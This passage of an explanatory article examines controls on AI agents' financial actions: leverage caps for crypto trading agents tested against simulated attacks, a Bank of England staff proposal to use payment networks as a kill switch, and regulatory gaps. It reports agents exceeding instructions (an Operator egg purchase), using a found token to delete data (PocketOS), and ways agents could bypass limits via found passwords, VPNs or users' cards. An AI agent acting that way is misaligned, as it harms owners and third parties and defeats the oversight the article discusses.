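*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to perpetual futures, which are crypto contracts with no expiry date. Traders often hold these with leverage, so their position is larger than the money they put up. The paper's system caps positions at three times the trader's money in calm markets, twice that money in volatile ones and the amount itself in extreme conditions. A trader with $10,000 could hold up to $30,000, $20,000 or $10,000 of contracts, and would lose up to $6,000, $4,000 or $2,000 if the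 price fell 20%, ignoring fees and forced sales.

The system also tightens limits when the agent's inputs may be untrustworthy, such as when the agent uses a downloaded add-on of doubtful origin. In one example, extreme market conditions halve the maximum position and the doubtful inputs cut the remainder by 60%, leaving 20% of the normal maximum. The same calculation gives a leverage cap of 0.5, but the system raises it to 1, the cap that market conditions alone would have set, so the doubtful inputs have no effect on leverage in this case.

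The system usually shrinks an oversized order instead of refusing it. If an agent asks for five times leverage in an extreme market, the system sends the order at one times leverage. This suits trading, where a smaller position is often still useful, but it would make little sense for a purchase at a fixed price.

Borjigin and colleagues replayed Bitcoin and Ether prices from the crypto exchange Binance for September to December 2025. The largest fall in the account's value was 3% with their system and 46% with an agent that had no limits. Smaller positions lose less in any losing period, so this result does not show that adjustable limits work better than fixed ones.

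About 73% of simulated attacks still succeeded, down from 100%. One of the paper's two definitions of success counts every attack the system does not block, which might include orders it shrank to a safe size. Even so, the result only weakly supports the claim that the agent cannot get around the limits. The lead author works at True Trading, which has an interest in such systems.

The system runs on the trader's side, between the agent and the exchange. An agent that found the trader's exchange password could bypass it, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found in a file. A limit at the exchange would still apply.

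### Denton's proposal for payment networks

Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) for placing limits on AI agents in the payment system itself. The article appeared on the Bank's staff blog, which does not necessarily represent the Bank's views.

Denton starts from the problem that an agent can run on cloud services in several countries and may have no single off switch. Some governments have tried to control AI through advanced chips, which are easy to detect, count and withhold and come from a concentrated supply chain. He argues that payments share these properties. He also expects money to make agents much more capable, since they could hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to copy themselves. Cutting off an agent's money would then work as a kind of kill switch.

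Denton's argument that this is practical relies on research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who found that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, such as major banks. Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it and block it. Governments already use banks and card networks in this way to enforce sanctions and stop money laundering. Denton argues that enforcement does not have to be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted behaviour sufficiently difficult.

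He suggests five possible measures:

- People would have to register any wallet, or payment account, that an agent controls.
- Financial firms would manage the software connections to their services more closely.
- Regulators could cap the value or number of an agent's payments, or restrict what it may buy.
- Payment firms would flag unusual activity by agents and refer it to someone who can act.
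- Authorities would have powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

People would keep their current freedom over their own accounts, and regulators could relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated. Denton suggests that central banks might hold the financial stability powers and consumer regulators might register wallets, though a new authority could do both.

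The caps on Stripe's cards protect the company that sets them. Denton's caps would also apply when an agent's owner is careless or malicious, so they could protect other people too. He does not suggest a figure. If each wallet could spend $1,000 a day, someone with 500 agents could register 500 wallets and spend $500,000 a day. The regulator would therefore need to add up spending across the wallets one person controls, much as the CFTC combines trading accounts.

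### Crypto and other gaps

Denton argues that most economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system, even though agents could use crypto instead. An agent with crypto would need to exchange it for ordinary money at some point, and regulators could watch those exchanges. He also expects crypto networks to concentrate around a few large exchanges and issuers over time, though he accepts that a decentralised system might need other solutions.

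Events since his article give evidence on both sides. Selig has asked CFTC staff to find legal ways for developers to offer decentralised trading in the United States. Cooley reports that President Trump has said the CFTC is working to bring in Hyperliquid, the most prominent exchange for perpetual futures. If such exchanges accept US regulation, more crypto trading will take place where regulators can impose limits. But participants at the August meeting worried about US customers who use VPNs to hide their location and reach foreign exchanges, which an agent could also do.

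On 13 April 2026, the SEC's staff also made it easier to trade some crypto assets without a broker. They said they would not object if certain providers, without registering as brokers, offered software for preparing and submitting trades in crypto securities, according to Data Matters Privacy Blog's *U.S. SEC Clears Path for Decentralized Crypto Asset Security Trading* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes that these providers may charge fees but may not recommend trades or handle customers' orders or assets. If an agent uses such software and no broker is otherwise involved, nobody has to apply the market access rule's checks.

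Payment networks can apply special limits to agents only if they can recognise agents' payments, and an agent may pay with its user's ordinary card. Denton cites Operator's egg purchase as an example of an agent exceeding its instructions, but Operator used Fowler's own card, which a register of agents' wallets would not have included. The schemes from Google and Mastercard could help networks identify these payments, but only when the agent uses them.

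A payment cap also cannot prevent harm that involves no payment, such as the deletion at PocketOS, and it does little to limit bills that arrive later. A bank could have refused AWS's charge to the DN42 operator, but the operator would still have owed the money.

### Who answers when the limit fails

The duties and proposals for finance differ mainly in whether anyone has to comply:

| Source of the limit | Who applies it | Is it compulsory? | Who answers for it |
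|---|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Broker | Yes | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls each year |
| FINRA's 2026 guidance on agents | Broker | No, though existing rules still apply | The broker, under its existing duty to supervise |
| AP2 payment instructions | Companies that handle the payment | Only if the user has included a limit | Left to existing arrangements for disputes |
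| Denton's proposal | Payment firms and regulators | It would be, if adopted | Not settled |

Only the market access rule names an officer who must certify the limits. Firms have also been fined for breaking it, including Knight and Merrill Lynch. FINRA's guidance on agents has no penalty of its own, but a broker that let an agent trade without suitable controls could break FINRA's existing rules, which require a reasonably designed system of supervision.

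None of these rules would require a shop to cap its refund agent's actions, or a company to cap those of a coding agent with access to a live database, though either may have other legal duties.

Penalties must fall on a person or company. Shajari points out that employees hold back partly because they could lose their jobs or reputations, and that agents have no such incentives. According to Denton, the law might assign responsibility for an agent's actions to its user, its developer, or the platform that hosts it. The market access rule avoids this choice by making the broker responsible for the checks, whoever is to blame for the order.

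Under the same approach, the card issuer would be responsible for capping an agent's spending, because it can refuse the payment. Whether the law should require a cap probably depends on who would bear the loss. If an agent can waste only its owner's money, an optional cap with a sensible default may be enough. The case for a compulsory cap is stronger when the agent's spending could harm people who never agreed to the risk.
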